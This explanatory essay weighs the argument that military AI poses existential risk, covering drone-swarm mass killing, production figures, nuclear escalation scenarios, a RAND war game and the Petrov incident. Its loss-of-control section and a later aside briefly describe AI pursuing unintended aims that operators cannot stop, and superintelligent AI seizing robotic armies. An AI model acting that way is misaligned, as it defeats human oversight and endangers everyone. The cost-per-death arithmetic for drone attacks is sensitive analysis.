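# The Existential-Risk Case Against Military AI

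## The argument and its terms

The existential-risk case against military AI is the argument that armed forces should keep advanced artificial intelligence out of some or all of their work because it could help cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover. Some researchers, disarmament campaigners and officials have made versions of it. The argument depends on claims about how likely and how large the harm would be, which other objections to military AI do not need.

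### What armed forces use AI for

Military AI here means AI that armed forces use for any purpose. In a book chapter on whether military AI could cause a global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke list logistics, intelligence analysis, cyber operations, early warning, missile defence and self-driving vehicles among its common applications. Armed forces have long used automation. Torpedoes that homed in on sound date from the Second World War, and in the first Gulf War US forces planned their transport with a scheduling program that, by the Pentagon research agency's own account, repaid thirty years of investment in AI.

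Much of the technology is still used in logistics. By September 2026, the US Defense Logistics Agency was running nearly 200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), as Konkel reported in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (2026). A case from intelligence work is more troubling. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model (a text-trained AI system that answers questions and drafts documents) to produce a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, but the military had begun planning a response, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Officials found the mistake only shortly before the operation, as Mehta (2026) reported in *US Military Nearly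 Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*.

AI also helps to choose targets. In the 2026 war with Iran, the US military used it to analyse intelligence and pick out possible targets, which greatly shortened the process, as Agahi notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). A related use is advising commanders. Tucker describes a tool for this in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026).

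An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Dozens of navies have for years had guns that shoot down incoming missiles this way, and Israel has the Harpy, a drone that circles until it finds a radar to attack. Their use against people is harder to establish. Maas and colleagues cite a 2021 UN report suggesting that a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya with no operator directing it.

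Nuclear warning is the most delicate use of military AI. Present US systems detect and track possible missile launches semi-automatically, and human operators interpret the results. Agahi reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. The Pentagon also wants AI that would merge radar, satellite imagery, video and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), its office for buying commercial technology, took bids for such a system until September 2026. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* requires data to be displayed within five seconds of arrival, with a goal of two, and requires outputs for automated command systems as well as for people. The call covers missile threats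 in general, not specifically nuclear ones.

### Terrible, catastrophic, existential

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. People could survive one, since Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, count a permanent dystopia as existential. A global catastrophe is smaller. Maas and colleagues set the threshold at one million deaths, occurring within minutes to several years and across several regions, though they admit that any threshold is open to dispute. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković had earlier said that ten million deaths would clearly qualify and ten thousand probably would not, and they left the range between unsettled.

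The atomic bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima killed at least 140,000 people, but by this threshold it was not a global catastrophe. An all-out nuclear war would be one. The US war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries alone. Even such a war would not clearly cause extinction. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, point out that experts have given extinction through nuclear war a relatively low probability, partly because the explosions themselves could not reach everyone. Extinction would have to come indirectly, over years, as land became uninhabitable and essential resources ran short.

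A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely but can't cause one alone. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) takes the usual example, a war between great powers, from the philosopher Toby Ord. Most of humanity might survive the fighting, but such a war could push governments to use weapons of mass destruction or develop worse ones, raising the risk of existential catastrophe during the war and perhaps long after it.

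The Chinese ship incident shows why the distinction matters. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) wrote that the use of AI in that incident "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species". For that to happen, US forces would have had to board or attack the ship, China to respond with force, the clash to escalate into nuclear war, and that war to kill everyone or permanently wreck civilisation. Each step is possible, but if each had a one-in-ten chance given the one before, the whole chain would have a one-in-ten-thousand chance. The incident is fair evidence that AI can be a risk factor, but it does little to show that humanity nearly died out in the spring of 2026.

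### The four premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Armed forces will give advanced AI a growing part in the use of force.
2. That growing part raises the chance of an existential catastrophe.
3. The benefits of using AI in this way do not outweigh the added risk.
4. Opposition can reduce the risk.

Therefore people should oppose these uses of AI.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the four premises or hold that opposing military AI would do more harm than it prevented.

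Good evidence, much of it from the armed forces' own purchasing, already shows that AI's role in the use of force is growing. It is less clear how fast that role will grow and how directly AI will be involved in attacks. Maas and colleagues, whose latest examples date from 2022, quoted the political scientist Michael Horowitz's view that most military algorithms would be used away from the battlefield, in areas such as logistics and training. They also expected awkward procurement rules and embarrassing accidents to slow adoption. Horowitz may still be right about the number of systems, but the targeting work in Iran shows that AI is closely involved in the process that leads to an attack.

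The claim that all this raises the chance of an existential catastrophe is a comparison. On one side is a world in which armed forces use AI in these ways, and on the other a world in which the same forces, with the same arsenals and the same quarrels, do not. An AI system's blunder cannot settle the matter by itself, since people blunder too. Some uses might even lower the risk. Technical faults have caused several false nuclear alarms in the past, and Agahi suggests that AI could help operators to recognise a faulty sensor before they mistake its signal for an attack. Against this, proponents of the argument offer four routes from military AI to catastrophe:

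- Mass killing: states or terrorists could release autonomous weapons in such numbers that the dead run into the millions or beyond.
- Nuclear escalation: AI in or around nuclear command and control (the people, sensors, communications and procedures that govern nuclear weapons) could help to turn a crisis into a nuclear war that no government wanted.
- Weakened safety through competition: governments racing for a military lead could put advanced AI into service before anyone knows how to keep it under control.
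- Loss of control: an AI system with access to weapons could pursue aims that its operators never intended, and they might be unable to correct or stop it.

Vold and Harris examine close variants of all four and conclude that weaponised AI would pose an existential risk indirectly, as one step in a longer chain of events, which would make military AI mainly a risk factor. They consider the loss-of-control scenario very unlikely and say it depends on assumptions about what an advanced AI system might want and how much power it might have to change the world. They wrote in 2021, when AI systems could do only narrow tasks, so the assumption about power is worth re-examining.

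Whether the benefits outweigh the added risk depends on a product. Write Δp for the rise in the chance of an existential catastrophe, L for the loss if it happens and B for the benefits of using the AI. The benefits fail to outweigh the risk when

Δp × L > B.

Suppose, for illustration, that military AI raises the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 80,000 lives, before counting anyone not yet born. This is why Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen can maintain that extinction need not be probable to be worth preventing. The same arithmetic is also the weak point of the case. At one in 100 million, the expected loss drops to 80 lives, and a modest military benefit would exceed it. Vold and Harris concede that such estimates are subjective and that nobody can check them against experience, so we cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth.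 A defender of the argument therefore has to show in some detail how military AI would lead to disaster, and cannot rely on the size of the stakes alone.

The remaining claim is that opposition can do some good. Protest may fail to reduce a real danger, for instance if one country gives up a weapon and its rivals do not. History is mildly encouraging. Maas and colleagues mention blinding lasers, radiological weapons and the deliberate modification of the environment as cases in which states and activists slowed or contained a weapon to a degree that few people had thought possible a few years before. They add that success depends heavily on how campaigners frame the issue and where they raise it. AI is a harder case than blinding lasers because it has many civilian uses, and a government that renounced its military use could keep most of the means to resume it.

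### Objections on other grounds

As Vold and Harris observe, the ethical debate about autonomous weapons has mostly concerned human dignity, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for what a machine does, and the principles of just war, such as the immunity of civilians. The number of people the weapons might kill has received less attention.

*WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General’s Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Acheson, 2025) calls for a worldwide prohibition on military AI without appealing to extinction. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a feminist peace organisation founded in 1915, sent the submission to the UN in April 2025. Acheson argues that decisions about force need human emotion and judgement, that AI amplifies gender and racial bias, that its military use invades privacy, that its data centres damage the environment, and that companies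 profit from the spread of violence. WILPF's opposition to war itself underlies these objections. The submission quotes a technology journal on worries about chatbots and nuclear war, but Acheson builds no argument on them. It also quotes the writer Dan McQuillan, who considers AI weapons dangerous because AI works badly, not because it is all-powerful.

Such objections differ in what would answer them. Better machines might answer an objection from the laws of war, if the complaint is that AI cannot distinguish civilians from combatants or judge when the harm to civilians would be excessive. They might also answer some complaints about bias, such as that a system misidentifies women or people with darker skin. Greater accuracy would not satisfy someone who thinks a machine violates the dignity of any person it kills, or a pacifist, who objects to all weapons. The existential argument is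 independent of all these objections. Acheson's case would be just as strong if military AI could never end humanity, and an AI weapon that fully obeyed the laws of war could still be part of an arms race that ended in disaster.

The two kinds of case partly overlap. Acheson argues that weapons which keep the attacker's own soldiers out of danger make governments more willing to use force. Vold and Harris describe the same effect as one way autonomous weapons might contribute to an existential catastrophe, by making tension between rival states more likely to turn into war. A reader can accept that these weapons make war more likely and still doubt that the resulting wars would threaten human survival.

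### All military AI, or only autonomous weapons

Opponents also differ over how much military AI they oppose. Some, like WILPF, want armed forces to give up AI altogether. Others object only to autonomous weapons, which the UN has discussed in separate talks since 2014. The General Assembly resolution that prompted WILPF's submission asked for views on military AI with a specific focus on areas other than autonomous weapons.

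The difference matters a great deal for the existential argument. A ban confined to weapons that select and attack targets on their own would not cover the language model behind the false report on the Chinese ship, the software that offers commanders new targets, or the programs that sort real missile tracks from false ones. None of these fires anything, but they bear more directly on the danger of nuclear escalation than most autonomous weapons do. Read literally, the same ban would cover a ship's last-ditch gun against missiles, which has no obvious way of ending humanity. A ban on all military AI would close the gap, but it would also forbid software that keeps track of spare parts. Maas and colleagues record a concern that AI in logistics or intelligence might indirectly lead to a global catastrophe. The false report on the Chinese ship gives some support to that concern about intelligence.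 The route to catastrophe is much harder to trace for logistics, and anyone who opposes AI there on existential grounds has to explain what it is.

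## Could autonomous weapons kill on the scale of extinction?

Mass killing by autonomous weapons is the most direct of the four routes to catastrophe, because the weapons themselves would do the killing without anyone having to misread a radar screen or start a nuclear war. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argued that small, cheap drones that find and kill individual people deserve to be called weapons of mass destruction. Campaigners call these drones slaughterbots, after a 2017 film by the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit whose views Aguirre was setting out.

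Aguirre counts a weapon as a weapon of mass destruction if one person can use it to kill many people with hardly any support. Guns, tanks and aircraft fail this test because deaths rise roughly in line with the number of people fighting. Slaughterbots would pass because one commander could release a hundred thousand of them without an army. Aguirre admits that the term "weapon of mass destruction" is loose. His test also sets no minimum number of deaths, so a weapon can pass it and still fall far short of causing a global catastrophe, let alone extinction.

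### The price of a death

Aguirre supposes that mass production could bring the price of a slaughterbot down to $100. He assumes that half of them fail and that getting them to their targets doubles the cost:

$100 × 2 ÷ 0.5 = $400 per death.

Killing 100,000 people would then cost $40 million, and Aguirre thinks the drones might fit into a single shipping container. The same calculation extends easily to larger death tolls.

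| Deaths | Drones needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200,000 | $40 million |
| 1 million | 2 million | $400 million |
| 8 billion | 16 billion | $3.2 trillion |

Killing one million people with autonomous weapons would cost less than many warships do. That would be enough for a global catastrophe if the deaths were spread across several regions. Killing everyone would cost far more than any state spends on its armed forces in a year.

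Aguirre did not extend the calculation that far, and it becomes less reliable as the number of victims grows. The first hundred thousand might be people in the streets of one crowded city, but the last would be in mountain villages, submarines and polar research stations, where no $400 drone would reach them. Mass production, however, would make each drone cheaper.

Maas and colleagues doubt that a state would choose drones for mass killing when it has other weapons available. They cite a price of $4.9 million for an American B61 nuclear bomb. Aguirre expects about 200,000 deaths from a 100-kiloton strike on downtown San Francisco, and a B61 that killed that many would cost about $25 per death, excluding the aircraft and decades of development. Maas and colleagues also cite a 1969 UN study on the cost of causing a civilian casualty per square kilometre, which it put at about $2,000 with conventional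 weapons, $800 with nuclear, $600 with chemical and $1 with biological ones. These figures do little to support their case, because at $400 drones would be cheaper than everything on the list except biological weapons, even before adjusting for half a century of inflation. Maas and colleagues themselves call the estimates outdated, and conclude only that swarms look somewhat less cost-effective than most weapons of mass destruction. They add that swarms may be easier to get, since making them requires no fissile material or toxins.

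### How many drones the world can make

Maas and colleagues also objected that there would be too few drones. In 2019 the defence information company Janes expected armed forces around the world to buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Shops and websites sold about five million consumer drones in 2020. Maas and colleagues inferred that no one could build a swarm able to kill a million people in the next decade or so without converting the whole civilian drone industry to weapons production. They accepted that a state facing a strong enemy might raise production quickly.

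Russia and Ukraine have since done that. Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (Euromaidan Press). *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that by July 2026 President Zelensky was claiming production of 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million with foreign money. Most are FPV ("first-person view") drones, which a pilot steers into the target using video from an onboard camera. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine puts the country's capacity for FPV drones alone at more than 8 million a year, across more than 160 companies.

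Most figures for Russia's drone production come from Ukraine, which has reasons to make the threat look large. In June 2025 Ukrainian intelligence expected Russia to make 2 million FPV drones that year (Kyiv Independent, *Russia aims to produce 2 million FPV drones in 2025*). The Ukrainian General Staff later said that Russia planned to make more than 7 million in 2026, an increase of 3 million, which implies a 2025 total of about 4 million (RBC-Ukraine, *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year*, 2026). Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, gave the 2026 plan as 7.3 million (Romanenko, *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs*, 2026). Comparable figures for China's military output are hard to find, but Chinese firms supply many of the components in Russia's drones. China could probably match either country if it chose to.

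At 8 million a year, Ukrainian factories would make the 2,000 attack drones in the Janes forecast in a little over two hours. The comparison is slightly unfair, since Janes was presumably counting larger and more expensive aircraft. But at that rate Ukraine alone could make two million drones in about three months, enough to kill a million people on Aguirre's assumptions, so a shortage of drones no longer rules out a global catastrophe.

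Production limits still rule out extinction. Ukraine and Russia together can make about 15 million FPV drones a year, and at that rate they would need about a thousand years to make 16 billion, or two for every person on Earth. Ukraine has roughly doubled its output every year since 2023, and if the two countries' combined output doubled ten more times, they could make that many in about a year. But Ukraine builds drones because its army uses them up at the front, and no army has a use for 16 billion.

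The war also casts doubt on Aguirre's 50% success rate. If half of the drones that Ukraine made in 2025 had each killed someone, at least two million people would have died, far more than actually did. Many of those drones did reconnaissance or targeted vehicles, and others attacked soldiers who had dug in and were jamming radio signals. Civilians caught in the open would be easier targets, so the rate for a massacre might be well above the battlefield rate, but 50% looks high for any population that knows an attack is coming.

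An FPV drone also needs a pilot. Eight million of them are closer to a very large stock of artillery shells than to the weapon Aguirre described, because killing with them still takes thousands of trained people. Software is starting to change this. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists the Russian Lancet, a drone that reportedly picks out targets by itself and has been widely used in Ukraine. The paper warns that such systems often fail in environments unlike those they were trained in, so a model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. This is a serious fault for an army that wants to hit tanks and spare civilians, but it matters much less to an attacker who wants to kill everyone in an area.

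### Range, shelter and defence

One critic raised practical objections in the comments under Aguirre's post. The critic wrote that a $100 drone has a range of about 100 metres, and that consumer models with a range of one to eight kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. In the critic's scenario, a swarm leaving a single shipping container at 20 kilometres an hour would need half an hour to spread over a radius of ten kilometres, and by then the noise and people's phones would have raised the alarm. Most people are inside a building or a vehicle at any moment, and the drones would soon run out of power. Using several containers would cover more ground but make the timing much harder. The critic also doubted that terrorists could obtain hundreds of thousands of killing machines, and noted that three years after the film nobody seemed to be building slaughterbots in public.

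Aguirre answered that nuclear war had not happened either, and that Turkey's Kargu drones showed how feasible such weapons were. He said the critic was assuming that attackers would improve little while defenders protected every soft target, and that having to protect them all would already be a heavy burden on the world. He gave some ground on terrorists, saying he thought smaller states were a far greater risk for attacks that kill more than a thousand people, but added that weapons sold to states can end up with other groups. The critic replied that anyone who imagines attackers improving should imagine the same of defenders.

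The critic was wrong to conclude from three quiet years that cheap killer drones were difficult to make or not very useful, since Ukraine's security council now attributes 60% of the Russian army's losses to FPV drones. The critic's argument about range has held up better. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) reports that Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day. Litnarovych's *Russia Could Soon Produce 500 Shahed and Jet Drones Daily* reports that Russia planned 110,000 for 2026, about 60,000 of them for attack. In both countries, that is between one and two long-range drones for every hundred FPV drones. FPV drones can threaten only people near the launch site.

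The evidence on defence is mixed. Zelensky says Ukraine shoots down more than 90% of ordinary Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, but only about 55% of the newer jet-powered ones (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). If defenders stopped 90% of Aguirre's drones and half of the remainder killed someone, each death would take 20 drones and cost $4,000. If defenders stopped only 55%, each death would cost about $890. The lower rate for jet-powered drones also shows how quickly an attacker can make a defence less effective.

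Small drones might be harder, or at least more expensive, to stop than Shaheds. A Ukrainian charity supplies interceptors that cost just under $2,000 each (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). That is a good price for stopping a Shahed but far too much for stopping a $100 drone. Walls and closed windows may be the better defence, at least while people can stay behind them.

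### What a catastrophic swarm would require

In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin restated the usual objections as conditions that would have to hold for drone swarms to become a global catastrophic risk. General AI would have to arrive late, after narrow AI and cheap manufacturing had matured. Drones would have to cost less than a dollar each. Defences would have to lag behind attackers, and the world's armed forces would have to adopt swarms as a strategic weapon that could kill civilians.

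The condition on price follows from Turchin's assumption that no superpower would spend more than about $100 billion on such a weapon. If there are ten billion people to kill and no drone fails, each drone can cost at most $10. Allowing for drone failures and delivery costs, as Aguirre does, lowers the limit to about $3, even for a population of eight billion. Turchin thought that mass production could bring the price down to nearly one dollar, and that factories might be able to make tens of billions of small military drones in the 2020s. Most of the decade has passed, and the two biggest known programmes are about a thousand times smaller than that.

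Delivering the drones would be another obstacle. Turchin estimates that a billion drones of 100 grams each would weigh 100,000 tons, so the 16 billion in the table would weigh 1.6 million tons. Only large cargo ships could carry that much, and the attacker would have to get the drones within a few kilometres of nearly everyone on Earth without any government reacting.

Turchin's other conditions do not look close to being met either. Russia and Ukraine build most of their drones for the front, and no state is known to plan to kill whole populations with them. The condition about general AI has become less likely to be met since Turchin wrote, because AI systems have become more general much faster than drones have become cheaper. If superintelligent AI arrives first, it could pose worse dangers, such as taking over whatever robotic armies exist.

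Turchin thought swarms alone were unlikely to cause extinction. He gave about a 1% chance to the whole chain of events, which included a delay in general AI, huge stockpiles of drones and a mistaken order to attack everyone. He shows no calculation for this figure, so it is best read as "improbable but not absurd". A swarm that killed nine people in ten would still leave some 800 million alive. He worried more about a world war in which nuclear weapons destroyed cities and bunkers, disease reached remote populations, and drones hunted people scattered in between. Drones would then be one risk factor among several. Aguirre similarly wrote in the comments that, in the medium term, autonomous weapons would threaten a global catastrophe mainly by setting off a nuclear war, unless they could replicate themselves.

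### Chemical and biological agents, and genocide

Maas and colleagues leave two cases open. In one, the drones carry a chemical or biological agent. Each drone could then kill many people, so an estimate that assumes one death per drone no longer applies. But Maas and colleagues argue that when drones carry heavier weapons, the supply of those weapons limits the attack. An attacker with little of a chemical agent gains little from more drones, and a contagious disease would spread from person to person without them. So the agent accounts for most of the danger and offers most of the opportunity to prevent an attack. Autonomy might still help a small group that had the agent but few people to deliver it, and Maas and colleagues say that research on the question is at an early stage.

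The other case is genocide by a state against people on its own territory. Most of the critic's objections do not apply here, because the victims are close by and have no air defences, and the state can keep searching for them for months. Aguirre warns that software could select people by ethnicity, language, clothing or individual identity, and that such selection would help ease the consciences of those who gave the order. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, a campaign page, adds perceived age, gender and religious dress to the list.

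A lack of weapons has rarely prevented a genocide. In Rwanda in 1994, the killers murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days, many with machetes. The organisers needed a great number of people willing to kill, and autonomous weapons could largely remove that need. A genocide carried out with such weapons is the most convincing use of Aguirre's definition, and it needs no new technology beyond reliable targeting software, since enough drones already exist. It could kill more than a million people, but it would not by itself be a global catastrophe, which has to strike several regions, and a state that kills selectively is not trying to kill everyone.

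Autonomous weapons might also lead to an existential catastrophe through repression. A second commenter under Aguirre's post suggested that they could make dictatorships more stable or less dependent on popular support, and thought this might be among their most troubling effects. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and Aguirre observes that a weapon unable to disobey removes that check. A permanent, worldwide dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe, but the commenter did not explain how one durable dictatorship would become permanent and global. Cheap drones might help a government keep power at home, but they would not obviously enable it to conquer nuclear-armed rivals.

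## How military AI could lead to nuclear war

Nuclear-armed states already have about 12,000 warheads and the missiles, aircraft and submarines to deliver them, so the limits on supply and range that constrain drone swarms do not apply. AI would only have to make a government more likely to use the weapons it has. Maas and colleagues see much more potential for a global catastrophe here than in autonomous weapons, and they describe six ways in which AI in, around or against nuclear forces could cause one.

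### From launch orders to submarine hunting

Military AI could lead to nuclear war most directly if a government automated part of the launch decision. Software might authorise a strike, or draw up targets that nobody checks once the order has gone out. A false alarm could then lead to a launch that no one could stop. The Soviet Union partly automated the decision with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone had switched it on in a crisis, it would launch the Soviet arsenal semi-automatically if its sensors detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. A few human operators remained in the chain. Some American commentators want a modern US version, but senior US defence officials reject the idea, and Maas and colleagues found few governments seriously interested. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published by AI Frontiers, predicts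 that no government will ever hand a launch to machines.

AI could also leave people in charge but give them less time to decide. A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and detecting it, assessing it and sending out orders use up much of that time. A president who believed that enemy AI could cripple American command networks within minutes would find it harder to wait for confirmation, even if the belief were false. Maas and colleagues point out that AI can put leaders under this pressure before anyone has deployed it.

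Nuclear forces also depend on many non-nuclear systems, such as power grids, intelligence databases and the vehicles that carry warheads. If software running a power grid cut off an early-warning radar during a crisis, the operators would lose sight of part of the sky and might mistake the fault for sabotage ahead of an attack. The false report on the Chinese ship is another example, since it came from an intelligence tool with no link to nuclear command.

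Leaders also act on what they read and hear, and AI makes false reports easy to produce. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read an invented news story in which Israel threatened a nuclear attack, and replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. That hoax needed no AI, but a language model could write thousands like it, and a third party could aim them at two rivals to try to start a war between them. Maas and colleagues call this catalytic escalation.

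Hackers with AI tools might disrupt nuclear command and control, deliberately or by accident. If one network carries both conventional and nuclear orders, an attacker who only wants to ground some aircraft will also disturb the nuclear chain of command, and the victim may conclude that a first strike is coming. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group, warns of this danger because the Pentagon plans to integrate conventional and nuclear command systems. When they wrote, Maas and colleagues had seen no evidence that states were systematically using AI-enabled cyberweapons, but AI has since become far better at finding flaws in software.

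Finally, AI could make nuclear weapons easier to find. Deterrence depends on each side's second strike, its ability to retaliate after an attack. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines. If cheap autonomous drones could follow those submarines, an enemy might be tempted to destroy them first, and British leaders might feel pressed to fire before they lost the chance. Drones sent only to watch could have the same effect, because the defender can't tell whether they are preparing for an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons might themselves knock out command posts and nuclear weapons very quickly.

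### A clash at machine speed

The physicist Mark Gubrud traces his support for a ban on autonomous weapons to 1988, when a US Navy air-defence system shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, he writes that human error seems to have been the decisive factor, but that the crew also relied too much on complex automation while short of time and unsure of the danger. He regards this as the classic way for a war to start by accident.

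Gubrud thinks the debate has dwelt too long on morality and law, and he bases his own case on human survival. Hostile teams design their weapons in secret, so nobody can test beforehand how the two sides' systems will react to each other. Networks of such weapons might start a war by accident and then escalate it faster than people could follow. He grants that governments may never let machines launch nuclear weapons, and that a war between the United States and Russia or China might stay conventional, but he does not want to take the risk. He also does not trust human supervisors to act as a fail-safe, because the weapons might already be fighting by the time the supervisors identified a false alarm.

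*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this danger to a stock-market flash crash. In May 2010, trading programs helped drive American share prices down by about 9% within minutes. Prices began to recover after a Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, but no similar institution could pause two opposing armies.

In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), defence researcher Burgess Laird describes how such a clash might reach nuclear forces. In his scenario, set around 2030, NATO is trying to expel a Russian invasion force from the Baltic states and sends autonomous swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. With automated systems on both sides, events might run as follows.

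1. A swarm searching for radars comes within range of a Russian missile battery on its automatic setting, and the battery fires.
2. The swarm's software marks the battery and its radars as targets and attacks them.
3. Russian software classifies the loss of several radars as the start of a larger raid and releases missiles at the swarm's bases.
4. NATO's systems respond to the missiles while officers on both sides are still working out who fired first.
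5. A Russian commander holds back some forces as a signal of restraint. The swarm's software treats the lull as an opening and presses the attack.
6. The Kremlin learns that radars and command links have gone dark. Its nuclear forces depend on some of the same networks, so it can't tell whether NATO is clearing the airspace or preparing to destroy the Russian arsenal. It comes under pressure to use nuclear weapons while it still can.

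The setting, the misread lull and the Kremlin's fear come from Laird. The exchange of automatic fire adds detail to Gubrud's general description. People still make the nuclear decision at the end, but they have little time and a poor idea of what has happened. A rule that only humans may launch nuclear weapons would therefore not interrupt any of these steps.

The last step is the least certain. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar in May 2024 and destroyed nuclear-capable bombers at their bases in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Leaders evidently do not treat every attack on their nuclear systems as the start of a first strike. But those were isolated attacks by a country without nuclear weapons, and the Kremlin had days to think about them. A NATO campaign that blinded much of western Russia within an hour would be far more alarming. Nuclear-armed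 states do take the threat of such attacks seriously. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) notes that they have begun to write advanced conventional weapons into their nuclear doctrines. Russia's doctrine, revised in November 2024, mentions a mass launch of aircraft, missiles and drones across its border as a possible reason for nuclear use.

### The RAND war game

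*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak, Button and colleagues, 2020) describes a war game run by RAND, an American policy institute. The game was set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and every side had AI and autonomous systems. The players were people, not language models as in later experiments, and they chose how much autonomy to give their machines. Yuna Wong, the lead author, explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the game was meant to find out whether decisions at machine speed would produce escalation at machine speed.

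The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, has published an account of the war game's moves. The United States began with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI adviser, to little effect. Japan and the United States then held exercises with their ships' missile defences on fully autonomous settings, and China only watched. On AI advice, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It also shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States decided this was intolerable and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard, causing the first deaths of the game. China replied with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory.

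Wong said afterwards that the machines had escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". The RAND summary also says that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, meaning a conflict more violent than either side had intended. But the sequence of moves suggests that speed was only part of the explanation. The autonomous missile defences provoked nobody, and people, not machines, decided to sink the submarine. Much of the trouble came from a blockade that the Americans could not interpret and from the ease of attacking uncrewed craft.

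The researchers concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines decide and people are exposed to attack. Losing a machine gives little cause for revenge. Japan and the United States played closer to the safer arrangement, which left them reacting to China's moves, so a commander who wants to win has a reason to prefer the more dangerous one.

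Wong and colleagues call their work exploratory. The game covered only conventional conflict and stopped before anyone used a nuclear weapon, although the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next. Other players might have chosen differently, and one game cannot show how the same players would have behaved without the machines. The game is reasonable evidence that AI can help a conflict escalate further than its participants want, but weak evidence that such a conflict would turn nuclear.

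### What Petrov added

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet bunker, monitoring computers that searched satellite data for American missile launches. A siren sounded and the word "Launch" appeared on the screen, according to a World Economic Forum article (2018). The system then reported five missiles. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He doubted the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed no missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

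Petrov had knowledge that the satellite system lacked, including a sense of what a real attack would look like. A program designed to pass on every alarm that met its technical criteria would have passed this one on, but a program that required confirmation from ground radar would have rejected it. The case therefore does not show that only a human could have caught the mistake.

The Petrov case does not show that he prevented a war. He had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might also have waited for the radar. One success is also too little evidence to estimate how often people get such judgements right, especially since Petrov is famous because he did. In 1988 an American crew in the Persian Gulf faced an uncertain warning, wrongly treated it as real and killed 290 people. A human check is most useful when the person has time, a second source of information and some reason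 to distrust the machine. Petrov distrusted his because it was unproven. An officer whose AI system had been right for ten years would have less reason to doubt it, and Kimball worries that people under stress will trust a computer's advice over their own judgement.

### Could AI lower the risk?

AI might give leaders more time. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) raises this possibility alongside its warnings about speed, and suggests that automation could make military communications more secure and harder to disrupt. If software cut the time needed to assess a radar track from five minutes to one, a president would have four more minutes to think. Communications that could survive an attack might help even more, because a government confident that it could retaliate after being hit has less need to launch on a warning.

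Better analysis could help before a crisis begins. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI could explore many more ways a conflict could unfold than human planners can, and so show leaders where escalation tends to get out of control. On this view, refusing to use AI also carries a risk, because leaders would have less evidence.

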